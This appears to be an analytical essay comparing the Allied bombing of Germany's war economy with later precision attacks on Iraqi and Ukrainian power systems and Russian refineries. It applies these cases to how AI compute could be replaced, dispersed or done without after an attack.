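The British Bombing Survey Unit, a smaller counterpart of the American Survey, estimated what bombing prevented by comparing monthly output in 21 heavily bombed towns and 14 largely untouched ones from April 1943 to June 1944. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) reports that output rose in both groups, but total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7 percent short of the others. War production fell only 6 percent short, because the German authorities had shifted most of the loss onto civilian goods.

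Comparing bombed towns with untouched ones probably understates the damage. If a raid stops a foundry that makes tank parts, a tank factory in an untouched town may lose production too, and that town's reduced output would become part of the baseline.

The British unit also estimated how much each branch of war industry could have produced in every quarter of the war. Harrison and Voth use these estimates to divide the campaign into three periods.

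| Period | Bombs on economic targets, per quarter | Of which on transport | Shortfall in war production |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1941 to March 1943 | 7,000 tons | 1,000 tons | none |
| April 1943 to June 1944 | 81,000 tons | 27,000 tons | 16 points |
| July 1944 to March 1945 | 285,000 tons | 113,000 tons | 123 points |

The points are on an index of German arms production that stood at 100 in early 1942 and 230 in February 1944. At that level, a 16-point shortfall is between 6 and 7 percent of what Germany could have produced. The figures allow for lost territory.

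From the second period to the third, the weight of bombs rose three and a half times and the shortfall almost eight times, so each ton did about twice as much harm. Harrison and Voth conjecture that the German government could protect arms production at civilians' expense as long as civilians could make do with less. But by 1943 civilian consumption was already 20 percent below its 1939 peak, and the Nazi leaders, who remembered the revolution of 1918, were afraid to cut it much further. On this account, further losses then fell on weapons. Better targets probably also explain part of the change. The Allies had begun the sustained attack on oil, whereas much of the earlier transport bombing had hit French railways before the invasion.

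Evidence from the railways supports the idea that bombing caused the final collapse. In 1944 the number of freight cars loaded fell steeply in the 23 German railway districts that came under heavy air attack, but not in the other eight. Arms production fell one or two months after rail shipments did. Harrison and Voth warn that Solly Zuckerman, who led the British survey, had a stake in this result because he had argued for bombing transport during the war.

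### Whether the Ruhr raids stopped arms production growing

Tooze told Laurence Rees in an interview that by the summer of 1943, British bombers had Germany's war economy "by the throat". The Ruhr's coal and steel were at the start of the production chain. When raids cut steel output and made it unpredictable, arms production stopped growing. Tooze thinks the RAF then made a serious mistake by turning to Berlin, which was too large, too far away and at the other end of the chain.

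In *The Wages of Destruction*, Tooze finds no sustained progress in German arms output between July 1943 and February 1944, which fits the timing of the bombing. How much output Germany lost depends on how fast it would otherwise have grown. The index of arms output had risen from 100 to about 230 in the 17 months to July 1943, or by between seven and eight points a month. At that rate it would have reached about 283 by February 1944, so actual output was almost a fifth below that trend by then. By July 1944 the same trend would have taken the index to about 322, and the actual figure was 330. By this rough measure, German industry had caught up within a year, but had lost a little over a month's output in the meantime.

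The figures for July 1944 call for some caution because, in a speech that August, Speer padded July's totals with the output he expected in the first week of August.

It is harder to show that the Ruhr raids caused the pause. Noble Frankland, who cowrote the British official history, calls the claim "very disputable" in *Finding the tools to finish the job* (Frankland, 2006), his review of Tooze's book. He was not quite neutral, since he also complained that Tooze had not read the official history.

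The sources disagree on how much steel Germany lost. Ehlers, in *Bombers, ‘Butchers,’ and Britain’s Bête Noire*, gives a shortfall of 400,000 tons, while HistoryNet gives 400,000 tons a month. The Survey's figures imply that the Ruhr could make about 1.3 million tons a month and that the raids cut production there by about a tenth. At that rate, it would take about three months to lose 400,000 tons. A loss of 400,000 tons every month is plausible only if it is measured against the higher output that planners had been counting on.

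Ehlers, who defends the British bombing campaign, also cites decrypted German messages about shortages of aircraft propellers and artillery parts. The decrypts in his notes date from January to March 1944, by which time the Americans had also bombed aircraft and bearing plants. The Ruhr raids probably contributed to the pause, but so did American raids, dispersal and the loss of ships carrying Swedish iron ore.

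Ehlers also relies on estimates by the historian Richard Overy that bombing left Germany with 35 percent fewer tanks, 31 percent fewer aircraft and 42 percent fewer trucks than it would otherwise have had. Applied to 1944, when Germany built about 18,300 tanks and 39,800 aircraft, these percentages imply that bombing prevented the production of roughly 10,000 tanks and 18,000 aircraft. Ehlers writes that Germany could have built 30,000 additional tanks and 55,000 additional aircraft, but those figures are close to what total production would have been without bombing, so "additional" is probably a mistake.

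### Guns, fighters and workers kept at home

Bombing also forced Germany to put much of what it did produce into air defense. In the summer of 1942, 60 percent of the Luftwaffe's strength was on the Eastern Front. According to Ehlers, only 21 percent of its fighters were there by July 1943, and 17 percent by January 1944.

The number of heavy anti-aircraft guns in Germany rose from 1,700 in early 1940 to 4,500 in early 1943, before the Americans had done much bombing. Many of these guns could also destroy tanks. According to Ehlers, a million people served anti-aircraft guns in Germany.

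Air defense also took a large share of industry. Speer recalled that in 1944 it needed between a fifth and a half of Germany's output of weapons, heavy ammunition, and optical and electronic equipment, depending on the product. Meilinger (2011), in *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe*, says it absorbed a third of the entire war economy by the Normandy landings. Estimates of the labor involved depend heavily on who counts as a repair worker. Meilinger counts 2.5 million people who cleared rubble, moved factories or repaired damage, whereas Speer put the number in air-raid services and repair at 1 to 1.5 million.

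O'Brien treats this diversion as one of the main results of the bombing. By his figures, as summarized in Balloons to Drones' *#BookReview*, aircraft took 40 percent of German production effort in May 1943, while the army got 30 to 35 percent at best. But Germany would have built many aircraft and submarines without any bombing, so the shares spent on them are an upper limit on what the bombers diverted.

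Counting the guns and crews kept at home also overstates how much they would have helped at the front. Many of the gunners were too old or too young for combat. Ehlers calculates that the aluminum in anti-aircraft fuses could have built 40,000 more fighters, but concedes that Germany lacked the pilots and fuel to make much use of them. The guns were useful at home too, since they shot down more Allied aircraft than German fighters did.

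By 1941 German raids had led Britain to employ 700,000 people full-time and 1.5 million part-time in air-raid and emergency services. Harrison and Voth add that the diversion of resources weakened British forces in the Mediterranean and the Far East. They still judge the German offensive a clear failure, because British war production kept climbing and the country's defenses were never in danger. Diversion hurt Germany more because it was much larger, lasted longer, and came while Germany was losing battles on the ground.

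Diversion has the advantage of working faster than destroying factories. By November 1942 German aircraft were leaving the Eastern Front for France to oppose raids on submarine bases. The raids did almost no damage because the bombs could not penetrate the bases' concrete roofs, but according to Ehlers the aircraft never went back to Russia.

### What the air war cost the Allies

The Survey counted 79,265 American and 79,281 British airmen lost in action, and more than 40,000 Allied aircraft lost or damaged beyond repair. These totals cover the whole air war in Europe, including support for the armies. Meilinger, a retired US Air Force pilot, counts all the lost men as dead, but the Survey does not, and the total probably includes many prisoners. He puts the Eighth Air Force's casualties at 44,483, of whom about 26,000 died, more than the 24,511 US Marines who died in the entire war.

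Losses were worst when bombing achieved least. In most of 1941 and 1942, the RAF's Bomber Command lost an aircraft for roughly every 50 tons of bombs it dropped. By the autumn of 1944, the figure was almost 500 tons, because the German fighter force had collapsed. Most of the bombing came after the loss rate had declined. According to Meilinger, 86 percent of the American bombs dropped on Germany fell after the Normandy landings.

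The United States spent $9.2 billion on heavy bombers, about 5 percent of its spending on armaments. This figure leaves out crews, fuel, airfields and escort fighters. According to the Survey, air forces as a whole accounted for 35 percent of American war production and 40 to 50 percent of British.

The Allies could afford such costs more easily than Germany could. By Tooze's figures, the combined economic output of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States in 1941 was 4.36 times Germany's, so equal spending on the air war would take more than four times as large a share of Germany's economy. For each plane lost, the Allies lost more men and a more expensive machine than Germany did, and in 1943 German air commanders calculated that they could win a war of attrition in the air. They had not allowed for how quickly the Allies could replace their losses.

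Meilinger concludes that the offensive was worthwhile because it shortened the war and saved tens of thousands of Allied lives. It very likely did shorten the war, but he does not estimate by how much, or what the same men and factories could have achieved if used differently.

### Civilian deaths

German officials counted 250,253 people killed by air attack between January 1, 1943, and January 31, 1945, including foreigners and members of the armed forces in the bombed cities. The Survey compared the count with the records of individual cities and found it too low. It estimated at least 305,000 killed and 780,000 wounded over the whole war. Historians' later estimates range from about 350,000 to 600,000 deaths.

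The exact number of deaths is unknown, partly because the Germans did not try to recover every body after a raid. The official count also stops two weeks before the Allies destroyed Dresden.

The Survey found that area raids on cities, which caused much of this suffering, did not substantially affect the course of arms production before the autumn of 1944. Factories usually stood on the edges of cities, where they escaped the worst damage, and production recovered within a few weeks. The later raids were much heavier and had a significant effect, but the Survey could not separate their effect from the other causes of the collapse.

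The raids also failed to make Germans force their government out of the war. The Survey found that people lost faith in victory and in their leaders but kept working under a police state that gave them little choice. More recent research by Maja Adena and colleagues suggests that bombing did encourage some resistance. Using court records from 911 towns, they found resistance groups in 12 percent of the bombed towns and 2 percent of the others, according to a summary that Voth, one of Adena's coauthors, wrote with Harrison.

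Larger towns were probably more likely both to be targets and to have resistance groups, so the timing of resistance is better evidence than its location. Among towns bombed at some point, the risk that resistance would start was 17.6 percent in months with a raid and 7.6 percent in months without one. Even so, the study found resistance in only 56 towns, and the resistance never threatened the government.

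### How long the damage took to reach the front

The delay between an attack and its effect on German forces varied widely between target systems.

| Target system | Main attacks began | Lowest output | Effect on German forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings | August 1943 | April 1944, about half of normal | None that the Survey could measure |
| Aircraft plants | Summer 1943 | December 1943 for the main fighters | Luftwaffe ineffective by spring 1944, mainly because of combat losses |
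| Oil | May 1944 | March 1945, when Ehlers puts aviation fuel output at zero, after a first low in September 1944 | Luftwaffe using its fuel reserve within 4 weeks and cutting training within 2 months; tanks stranded after 7 months |
| Transport | September 1944 | March 1945 | Troop movements slower within about a month; serious trouble for all military traffic after 4 months |

Tooze points out that even the simplest German fighter took six months to go from raw material to finished aircraft. A steel shortage in January might therefore not reduce fighter deliveries until the summer, since factories could go on finishing the aircraft they had already started. Tank production peaked in December 1944, three months after the railways began to fail.

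Once deliveries do fall, an army still has the weapons it already holds, and how long they last depends on how fast it loses them. If it receives no replacements, the share it has left is:

share left = (1 − share lost each month)^months

Without replacements, an army that loses a tenth of its tanks each month still has 53 percent of them after six months, while an air force that loses half its fighters each month has less than 2 percent. The Luftwaffe was losing about half its fighters each month from March to June 1944, so it depended almost entirely on new aircraft and pilots, but the army could have fought for much longer on what it had.

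Losing fuel or transport affects forces sooner, because it limits their use of weapons they already have. The army reduced the effect of both losses for a time by taking priority over civilians, but it could not do so indefinitely.

The German record mostly supports Pape's argument that attacks on industry matter only in long wars. German arms production first fell measurably short of its potential more than three years into the war, and Germany fought for another two years after that. Attacks on oil are a partial exception, because they left the Luftwaffe short of fuel within weeks.

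The bombing also had more effect because the Allies were fighting Germany on the ground. Harrison and Voth conclude that it succeeded economically only in combination with the blockade and the Allied victories on land. O'Brien plays down the land battles, pointing out that the equipment Germany lost in them was modest compared with what its factories made. The 2,000 tanks it lost at Stalingrad, for example, were about six weeks' production at the 1944 rate. Harrison objects that this gives too little weight to the 800,000 men lost there and to the territory that armies take and hold. The land battles also forced Germany to keep replacing weapons, so lost production did more damage than it would have if the army had not been fighting and had used up very few tanks.

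## Power stations and refineries under precision attack since 1991

Allied planners expected to send hundreds of bombers against each large German power station, a job one aircraft can now do. Three later campaigns test whether the German record still applies, because the attackers used accurate weapons against the same kinds of target. The American-led coalition bombed Iraq's power stations in 1991, Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system since 2022, and Ukraine has attacked Russia's refineries, most heavily since August 2025.

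### Weapons per target

Hallion argues in *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* that precision weapons revolutionized warfare. In the Second World War, 108 B-17 bombers had to drop 648 bombs for a 96 percent chance of two hits on a German power station measuring 400 by 500 feet. In 1991, one aircraft with two laser-guided bombs could expect the same result.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* (1997), a study by US government auditors, covers 21 electricity targets from the 1991 campaign. The auditors judged that 11 of them needed no further attack. Aircraft had dropped an average of 5.4 tons of guided bombs and 49.8 tons of unguided bombs on each of those 11. Hansell's estimate for Germany's power stations works out at 540 to 740 tons per target, about 10 to 13 times the combined 1991 average.

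Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* objects to the GAO auditors' averages and counts 2.2 guided weapons per target destroyed, with the second often dropped as insurance. The magazine's figure and the auditors' probably measure different things, since a power station is one target on a map but contains many separate points to hit. The 1991 war was also only a partial test of precision bombing, since guided weapons made up 7,400 of the 84,200 tons dropped, according to Human Rights Watch.

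Weather still interfered with bombing, as it had over Germany. The F-117, a stealth aircraft that carried only guided bombs, dropped no bombs on a quarter of its planned strikes, mostly because of cloud. The air force claimed that 80 percent of the F-117's bombs hit, but GAO found evidence for only about 55 percent. A planned strike therefore had a 41 to 60 percent chance of hitting its target.

### Iraq's power stations in 1991

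Iraq's power stations could produce about 9,500 megawatts, and demand had never exceeded 5,160, so in principle the country could lose 46 percent of its capacity and still meet demand. In the first two days of the war, the coalition hit 11 power stations and seven transformer stations, and most cities in central and southern Iraq were without power by the second night. By the end of the war, six weeks later, bombing had damaged, destroyed or cut off about 88 percent of capacity.

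In 1991 the coalition attacked most of Iraq's national power system in two nights, before engineers could repair anything or find substitutes. This speed is the best evidence for the objection, because no air force in 1943 could have hit every German ball-bearing plant at once, as Speer thought necessary.

The bombers still had to hit most of the stations between two and five times, and one of them 13 times. Analysts often could not tell from photographs whether a station had stopped working. In late January, Iraqi engineers also started up an idle hydroelectric station near Samarra, which the coalition then attacked.

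The blackout came quickly but had limited effect on Iraq's forces. It pushed air defenses, communications and chemical weapons plants onto backup generators, as planners intended, but American researchers later found no hard evidence that losing the grid had hampered Iraq's leaders or turned the public against them. The attacks on oil had even less military effect. The coalition put more than 90 percent of Iraq's refining capacity out of action, but the army had enough fuel for weeks or months of fighting, and the ground war lasted 100 hours.

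Repairs took months. Reuters' *Baghdad May Not Have Full Power for a Year* reported an Iraqi engineer's wartime prediction that restoring the city's full supply would take at least a year. Musings on Iraq's *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016), a blog post, cites a Harvard study that found generation at 20 to 25 percent of prewar capacity four months after the fighting. If the Harvard team used the same capacity figure, that was enough to meet 37 to 46 percent of prewar peak demand. By mid-1992 Baghdad's main power station was reportedly back to 90 percent of its capacity, despite sanctions and an early forecast that repairs would take two years.

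Civilians bore most of the harm. Greenpeace estimated that the bombs killed about 2,300 civilians. Far more died afterwards, when water purification and sewage plants had no power. One estimate, promoted by the Greenpeace researcher William Arkin, put deaths between April and December 1991 at 70,000 to 90,000 above normal. A household survey in *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991) estimated that mortality among children under five had risen by 380 percent. Neither figure isolates the effect of the blackout, because sanctions and the Iraqi government's own priorities also caused deaths. American planners had meant to spare the equipment that would take longest to replace, but bombers often hit it anyway. The planners had also assumed that they would soon be helping a new government with repairs, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power and the help never came.

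### Ukraine's power system since 2022

The war in Iraq was too short to show how repair holds up under sustained attack, but Ukraine's engineers have been rebuilding between strikes for four years. According to the International Energy Agency, Ukraine's dispatchable capacity (power it can call on at any hour) fell from about 38 gigawatts to 19 in 2022. It fell further, to 12, after heavy attacks in spring 2024, and by the end of that year Ukraine had restored 3 gigawatts.

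Bombing caused only part of Ukraine's loss of generating capacity. The Polish institute IES (2026) cites an estimate by the Kyiv Energy and Climate Lab that Russia has destroyed 16 gigawatts and severely damaged another 6.5, while a further 16 lie in occupied territory. Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, gave a higher figure in August 2026, saying that Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80 percent of a prewar 54 gigawatts, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*. The lab's estimate of destroyed and damaged capacity comes to 42 percent of that total, or 71 percent with the occupied plants. The gap may partly reflect attacks between the two estimates, but Shmyhal also had reason to stress how badly Ukraine needed help.

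The winter of 2025–26 was the hardest so far for Ukraine's power system. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported that Russia had damaged more than nine gigawatts of capacity since October, and that crews had partly restored 3.5 gigawatts of it by early March. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's attacks push Ukraine's energy system to the brink* put available capacity in January at about 12 gigawatts, against demand of 16.5 to 18. Ukraine had about the same capacity after the attacks of spring 2024, so repairs and new plants had roughly kept pace with almost two years of damage.

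More than 14,000 workers carried out the repairs, and Shmyhal said they had restored 85 percent of generation at thermal power plants and 66 percent at hydroelectric ones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has restored nearly half of the power generation Russia wiped out*. Both shares are much higher than the overall figure of nearly half, probably because plants that supply cities with both heat and power recovered more slowly. A shortage of spare parts limited repairs. In January 2026, a Ukrainian embassy wrote in an appeal for aid, *Request for help from the embassy*, that energy companies had no power transformers left in reserve.

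Electricity imports helped Ukraine quickly but could not cover its shortfall. Ukraine connected its grid to the rest of Europe's in 2022, and DiXi Group's *In December Ukraine imported the largest amount of electricity* shows imports rising within a day or two of each mass attack. Two days after the attack of December 6, 2025, they were up 81 percent. Léry Moffat's *Ukraine's electricity imports hit record high as Russian attacks devastate energy system* (2026) reports that Ukraine imported a record 900 gigawatt-hours in January. That is an average of 1.2 gigawatts, while the shortfall at peak hours was between four and six gigawatts. Scheduled blackouts made up much of the difference.

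Ukraine has also added small solar installations, other local generators and batteries. A small generator can supply a nearby hospital or pumping station even when the grid fails, whereas Germany's scattered aircraft workshops could not finish a fighter until trains had brought the parts together. Solar panels generate little power on winter evenings, when demand is high.

There is little evidence that Russia's attacks have weakened Ukraine's forces. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), from the Polish state research center OSW, concludes that Russia significantly weakened the power system but again failed to paralyze it. It also concludes that the attacks did not disrupt gasoline and diesel deliveries, because Ukraine had many suppliers. But residents of Kyiv went without power for long periods, and some districts lost their heating.

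### Russian refineries in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine's refinery campaign had little effect on Russian output at first. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Strikes Take 20% of Russia’s Oil Refining Offline* reports that strikes between August and October 2025 disabled a fifth of Russia's refining capacity but cut output by only 3 to 6 percent. Russia could refine about 6.6 million barrels a day and had been refining about 5.4 million. Losing a fifth of capacity left 5.3 million, so restarting idle units made up for most of the damage. The same arithmetic applies to any industry with idle plants:

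highest possible output = the smaller of normal output and (total capacity − capacity out of action)

On these figures, Russia could lose about 18 percent of its capacity without reducing output, provided the idle units were in the right places. Any loss beyond that reduces output directly. Vakulenko (2025), in *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia's Oil Refining Capacity?*, judged the damage serious but probably not critical. That was a fair assessment in October 2025, but Ukraine's attacks went much further in 2026.

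The damage is hard to measure because Russia has stopped publishing its fuel output, so most estimates come from anonymous industry sources or from Ukraine. They also count different things, with some covering only capacity that has stopped and others including refineries still running at a reduced rate. Euromaidan Press' *General Staff says Ukraine knocked out 42% of Russia’s refining* compares several estimates, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian drones have knocked out nearly a third of Russia’s oil refining* (2026) calculates its own. Two later news reports, The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say* and RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels*, cover November.

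| Period | Share of refining capacity hit | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 20% | Industry sources, in Kyiv Post |
| May 2026 | 32% | Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| June 2026 | 33–40% | IEA and industry sources, in Euromaidan Press |
| Early July 2026 | 42% | Ukraine's General Staff, a belligerent, in Euromaidan Press |
| Late October to mid-November 2026 | 54% | Industry sources, in The Jerusalem Post |
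| To the end of November 2026 | Over 60% | Bloomberg, in RBC-Ukraine |

By November the spare capacity was gone. Attacks since late October had hit refineries with a combined capacity of about 500,000 tons a day, out of a national total of 930,000. That left 430,000 tons of undamaged capacity, and output had fallen to about 400,000.

The average loss over a longer period was smaller than the loss on the day of lowest output. In mid-November the same industry sources put average output for the month so far at only 5 to 10 percent below September and October. Output then stayed low, and the analytics firm Kpler estimated that it averaged 3.2 million barrels a day over the whole of November, down from 4.2 million in October.

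Repeated attacks made repairs slower, as they had at Leuna. In 2025 refineries typically stopped for two weeks to a month, according to the blog OSINTukraine (2026). The Moscow refinery stopped after a strike on May 17, 2026. After several more strikes in June, industry sources expected it to stay shut for at least six months (The Moscow Times, *Moscow Oil Refinery Unlikely to Resume Production Until 2027*, 2026). Sanctions add to the delay because Russian refineries depend on foreign components. *Running on empty* (Voloshin, 2026) found at the end of August that repairs were falling behind new damage.

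Refineries recovered quickly when Ukrainian strikes eased for about two weeks after President Trump announced an energy ceasefire on October 11. They used the time for repairs, and by the end of the month output had passed 700,000 tons a day, roughly a quarter above its average for September and October. About 20 days of almost daily attacks then cut output to 400,000 tons a day.

Russia could also protect its own drivers by exporting less fuel, and it could export the crude oil it was unable to refine. In September 2025 its revenue from fuel exports fell by $440 million from the previous month, while revenue from crude rose by $200 million, according to IEA figures in UNN's *Drone strikes will hinder Russian oil refineries until mid-2026*. By the summer of 2026 these measures were no longer enough to prevent shortages. *Ukrainian drone attacks on oil refineries* (Litvinova, 2026) describes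 rationing in many regions and queues lasting hours, and quotes a rare admission of the problem by President Putin. Russia, which had been the world's second-largest diesel exporter, made a deal to use a small refinery in Kazakhstan, and in October and November it imported more diesel than in any similar period since at least 2006.

Shortages among Russia's forces are much less documented. The Ukrainian article *42% of Russian Processing Capacity Shut Down* (razomua.media) claims that lower output is already affecting supplies to the front. That is plausible, since diesel production in November was more than 35 percent below its 2023 level, but an army can usually take fuel from civilians before it runs short itself, as Germany's did.

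### Attacks without crews

Attackers can sustain much higher loss rates with drones than with crewed bombers. The Americans stopped flying deep into Germany without escorts in October 1943 after losing about 60 bombers in one raid. In December 2025, Russia's defense minister claimed that his air defenses stopped 97 percent of the roughly 3,700 drones that Ukraine launched each month, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drone strikes cost Russian oil industry over $12 billion*. No air force could keep flying crewed aircraft at that rate of loss. Even if the claim is true, about 110 drones a month still got through to targets of all kinds, which is compatible with the Ukrainian security service's claim of 160 successful strikes on Russian oil sites in 2025.

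Each drone that gets through does limited damage because its warhead is small. Ukraine has made up for this by sending large waves at the same refineries again and again. By some estimates this costs $1 billion a month, and some analysts doubt Ukraine can keep paying for it.

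## How AI compute could be replaced, dispersed or done without

Russia's refineries used idle capacity to make up for damage from Ukraine's attacks until that capacity ran out. AI compute has little idle capacity, because demand for it exceeds supply, but AI developers can make up for losses in ways that producers of bearings, aircraft and fuel could not. They can copy a finished model to another site, and they keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer chips. The supply of new chips has also grown faster than German arms production did under Speer.

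### How concentrated AI compute is

Analysts often count AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would have the same computing power. About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and 10 percent in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

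Individual sites hold much smaller shares. In September 2026 the database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, an average of about half a percent each. The largest site has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, probably two or three percent of the total. Epoch AI found that computing power at the largest site has doubled every seven months. The world total has grown almost as fast, so the largest site's share has been fairly steady.

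Schweinfurt made half of Germany's ball bearings. Germany's power stations are a closer match for AI compute, since the 45 largest held almost 40 percent of capacity.

AI compute looks much more concentrated if the target is one company's project, as it would be under MAIM. Figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) imply that at the end of 2025 a single campus held up to half of the compute one leading developer used.

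Some of China's compute is hard to locate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. An attacker who knew only about the large, visible sites could underestimate how much compute was left, as the British did with German stocks of bearings.

### How long replacement takes

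The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. German arms output in its best sustained period, the 17 months to July 1943, grew at a rate of about 1.8 times a year. This growth would help a country recover. Suppose that an attack destroys part of its compute but leaves its chip supply and its unfinished data centers alone, so that deliveries continue as planned. The country regains its former level after:

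years to recover = ln(1 + share lost) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

| Share of compute lost | Recovery if the stock was tripling each year | Recovery if the stock was doubling each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 month | under 2 months |
| 25% | 2½ months | 4 months |
| 50% | 4½ months | 7 months |
| 100% | 7½ months | 12 months |

Even a country that lost all its AI compute would recover within a year, because it had already planned to add that much in that time. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. This slower rate may become the better guide to future growth.

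The table covers a single attack, but an attacker who returned every few months could destroy the new sites as they opened. The table also measures recovery against the country's own past, and by the time the country is back at its old level, its rivals will have moved ahead.

Replacing a particular site takes longer than replacing its computing power somewhere else. Chips are the quickest part to replace. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install delivered hardware in early 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, though GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for gigawatt-scale sites. Manufacturers usually build large electrical transformers to order, which can take more than a year.

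Chip factories take even longer to build. C.C. Wei, the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, says in remarks quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that a new one takes two to three years. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, but Wei expected this to add almost nothing to output that year and to raise it significantly only in 2028 and 2029.

Chips on their way to data centers are a modest reserve, like the German bearings in transit. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation took. Installing the rest faster would provide a one-time gain, and buyers were already waiting for those chips.

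### Moving compute to more urgent work

In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research, including training, and the rest to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a developer with that split lost 30 percent of its compute, it could keep all its research going by cutting compute for customers by 60 percent. It could also postpone experiments to protect one important training run, since experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The German government similarly diverted nitrogen from farmers to explosives factories.

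A government could go further and take compute from other companies. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other software. Companies already rent compute from each other on a large scale. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

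However, the AI chips in these totals are not fully interchangeable. Google and Amazon design their own, and engineers have to adapt software written for one kind of chip before it runs well on another. German factories had a similar problem when they had plenty of bearings but not the size they needed.

This cushion is also likely to shrink. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that hold 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Within five years they would hold about 80 percent, leaving little to take from anyone else.

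Renting compute abroad would help a small AI power more than a large one. The US has 72 percent of the world's compute, and countries other than the US and China have about 18 percent. If the US lost half of its compute, renting all of that 18 percent would replace only half the loss. If China lost half of its compute, it could replace the loss by renting less than a third of that capacity, provided the owners agreed. Chinese companies already rent some compute abroad, which the national totals in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leave out.

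The owners might refuse access, or be pressured to refuse it. The US could press cloud companies and host governments to limit China's access, much as the Allies pressed Sweden over ball bearings. The Modern War Institute essay by Vogt and Kollars suggests that Beijing might pressure Malaysia to deny American firms the use of data centers there. Foreign sites may also be less safe. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in the United Arab Emirates, where Iran has since struck data centers.

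### Copying models and using fewer chips

A finished model is a file of numbers. The largest model whose details Epoch AI knew in 2025 had two trillion of them. At two bytes each, that is four terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. If the developer keeps a copy of the model elsewhere, destroying the data center that trained it does not destroy the model. Developers also save their progress during training, so after an attack on an unfinished model they lose the work done since the last saved copy and the time it takes to find other chips.

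Nothing in the German war economy could be copied the way a trained model can. Engineers could store a fighter's drawings, but replacing a destroyed fighter still took materials and months of labor. A copied model still needs chips to run on, though far fewer than its developer used to train it. Each extra copy also gives spies another chance to steal the model, so a developer worried about theft has a reason to keep few copies.

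Better algorithms reduce the number of chips developers need. CNAS cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer that lost half its chips could train the same model on the rest eight months later. German designers also cut their use of ball bearings by about half, but could do so only once. Models are also becoming more efficient to run. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

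Better algorithms are a poor substitute for lost chips in a race, because a rival that finds or copies the same improvements also gains from them and has more chips to use them on. Finding improvements also takes compute for experiments. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model with far fewer chips a little more than four months after o1 came out, though many people believe it drew on OpenAI's know-how. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, report that DeepSeek then had to delay its next model because it lacked compute.

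### Training across several sites

Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The simplest way to spread the work across several sites is to give each one a full copy of the model and a share of the data. Each site calculates how the model's numbers should change, the sites average their results over a network, and each site applies the average to its copy before the next round.

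Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The model would have 72 trillion numbers, 36 times as many as the largest one mentioned above, and each round of calculation would take about five seconds. The time needed to combine the results is:

synchronization time = signal delay + (size of the model ÷ network capacity)

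Light takes 24 milliseconds to cover the network. At 16 bits per number, the model is about 1.15 quadrillion bits, which a link carrying six quadrillion bits a second can send in about 190 milliseconds. Together, the two delays add about 220 milliseconds, or less than 5 percent of each round, so a run that takes 100 days at one site would take at most five days longer. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

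Dispersal cost the German aircraft industry far more, but the Germans were moving factories that were already working, often while under attack. The low figure for AI assumes that developers plan for several sites from the start. A company that wanted to connect separate campuses after an attack would first have to lay fiber between them.

Another approach needs much less network capacity. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google method in which groups of chips each train their own copy of a model and regularly send parts of it to a central program. The program merges whatever has arrived and does not wait for a group that has failed. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a system with eight groups spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a standard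 method that reorganizes all the chips after every failure. The two methods produced models that did about equally well on tests.

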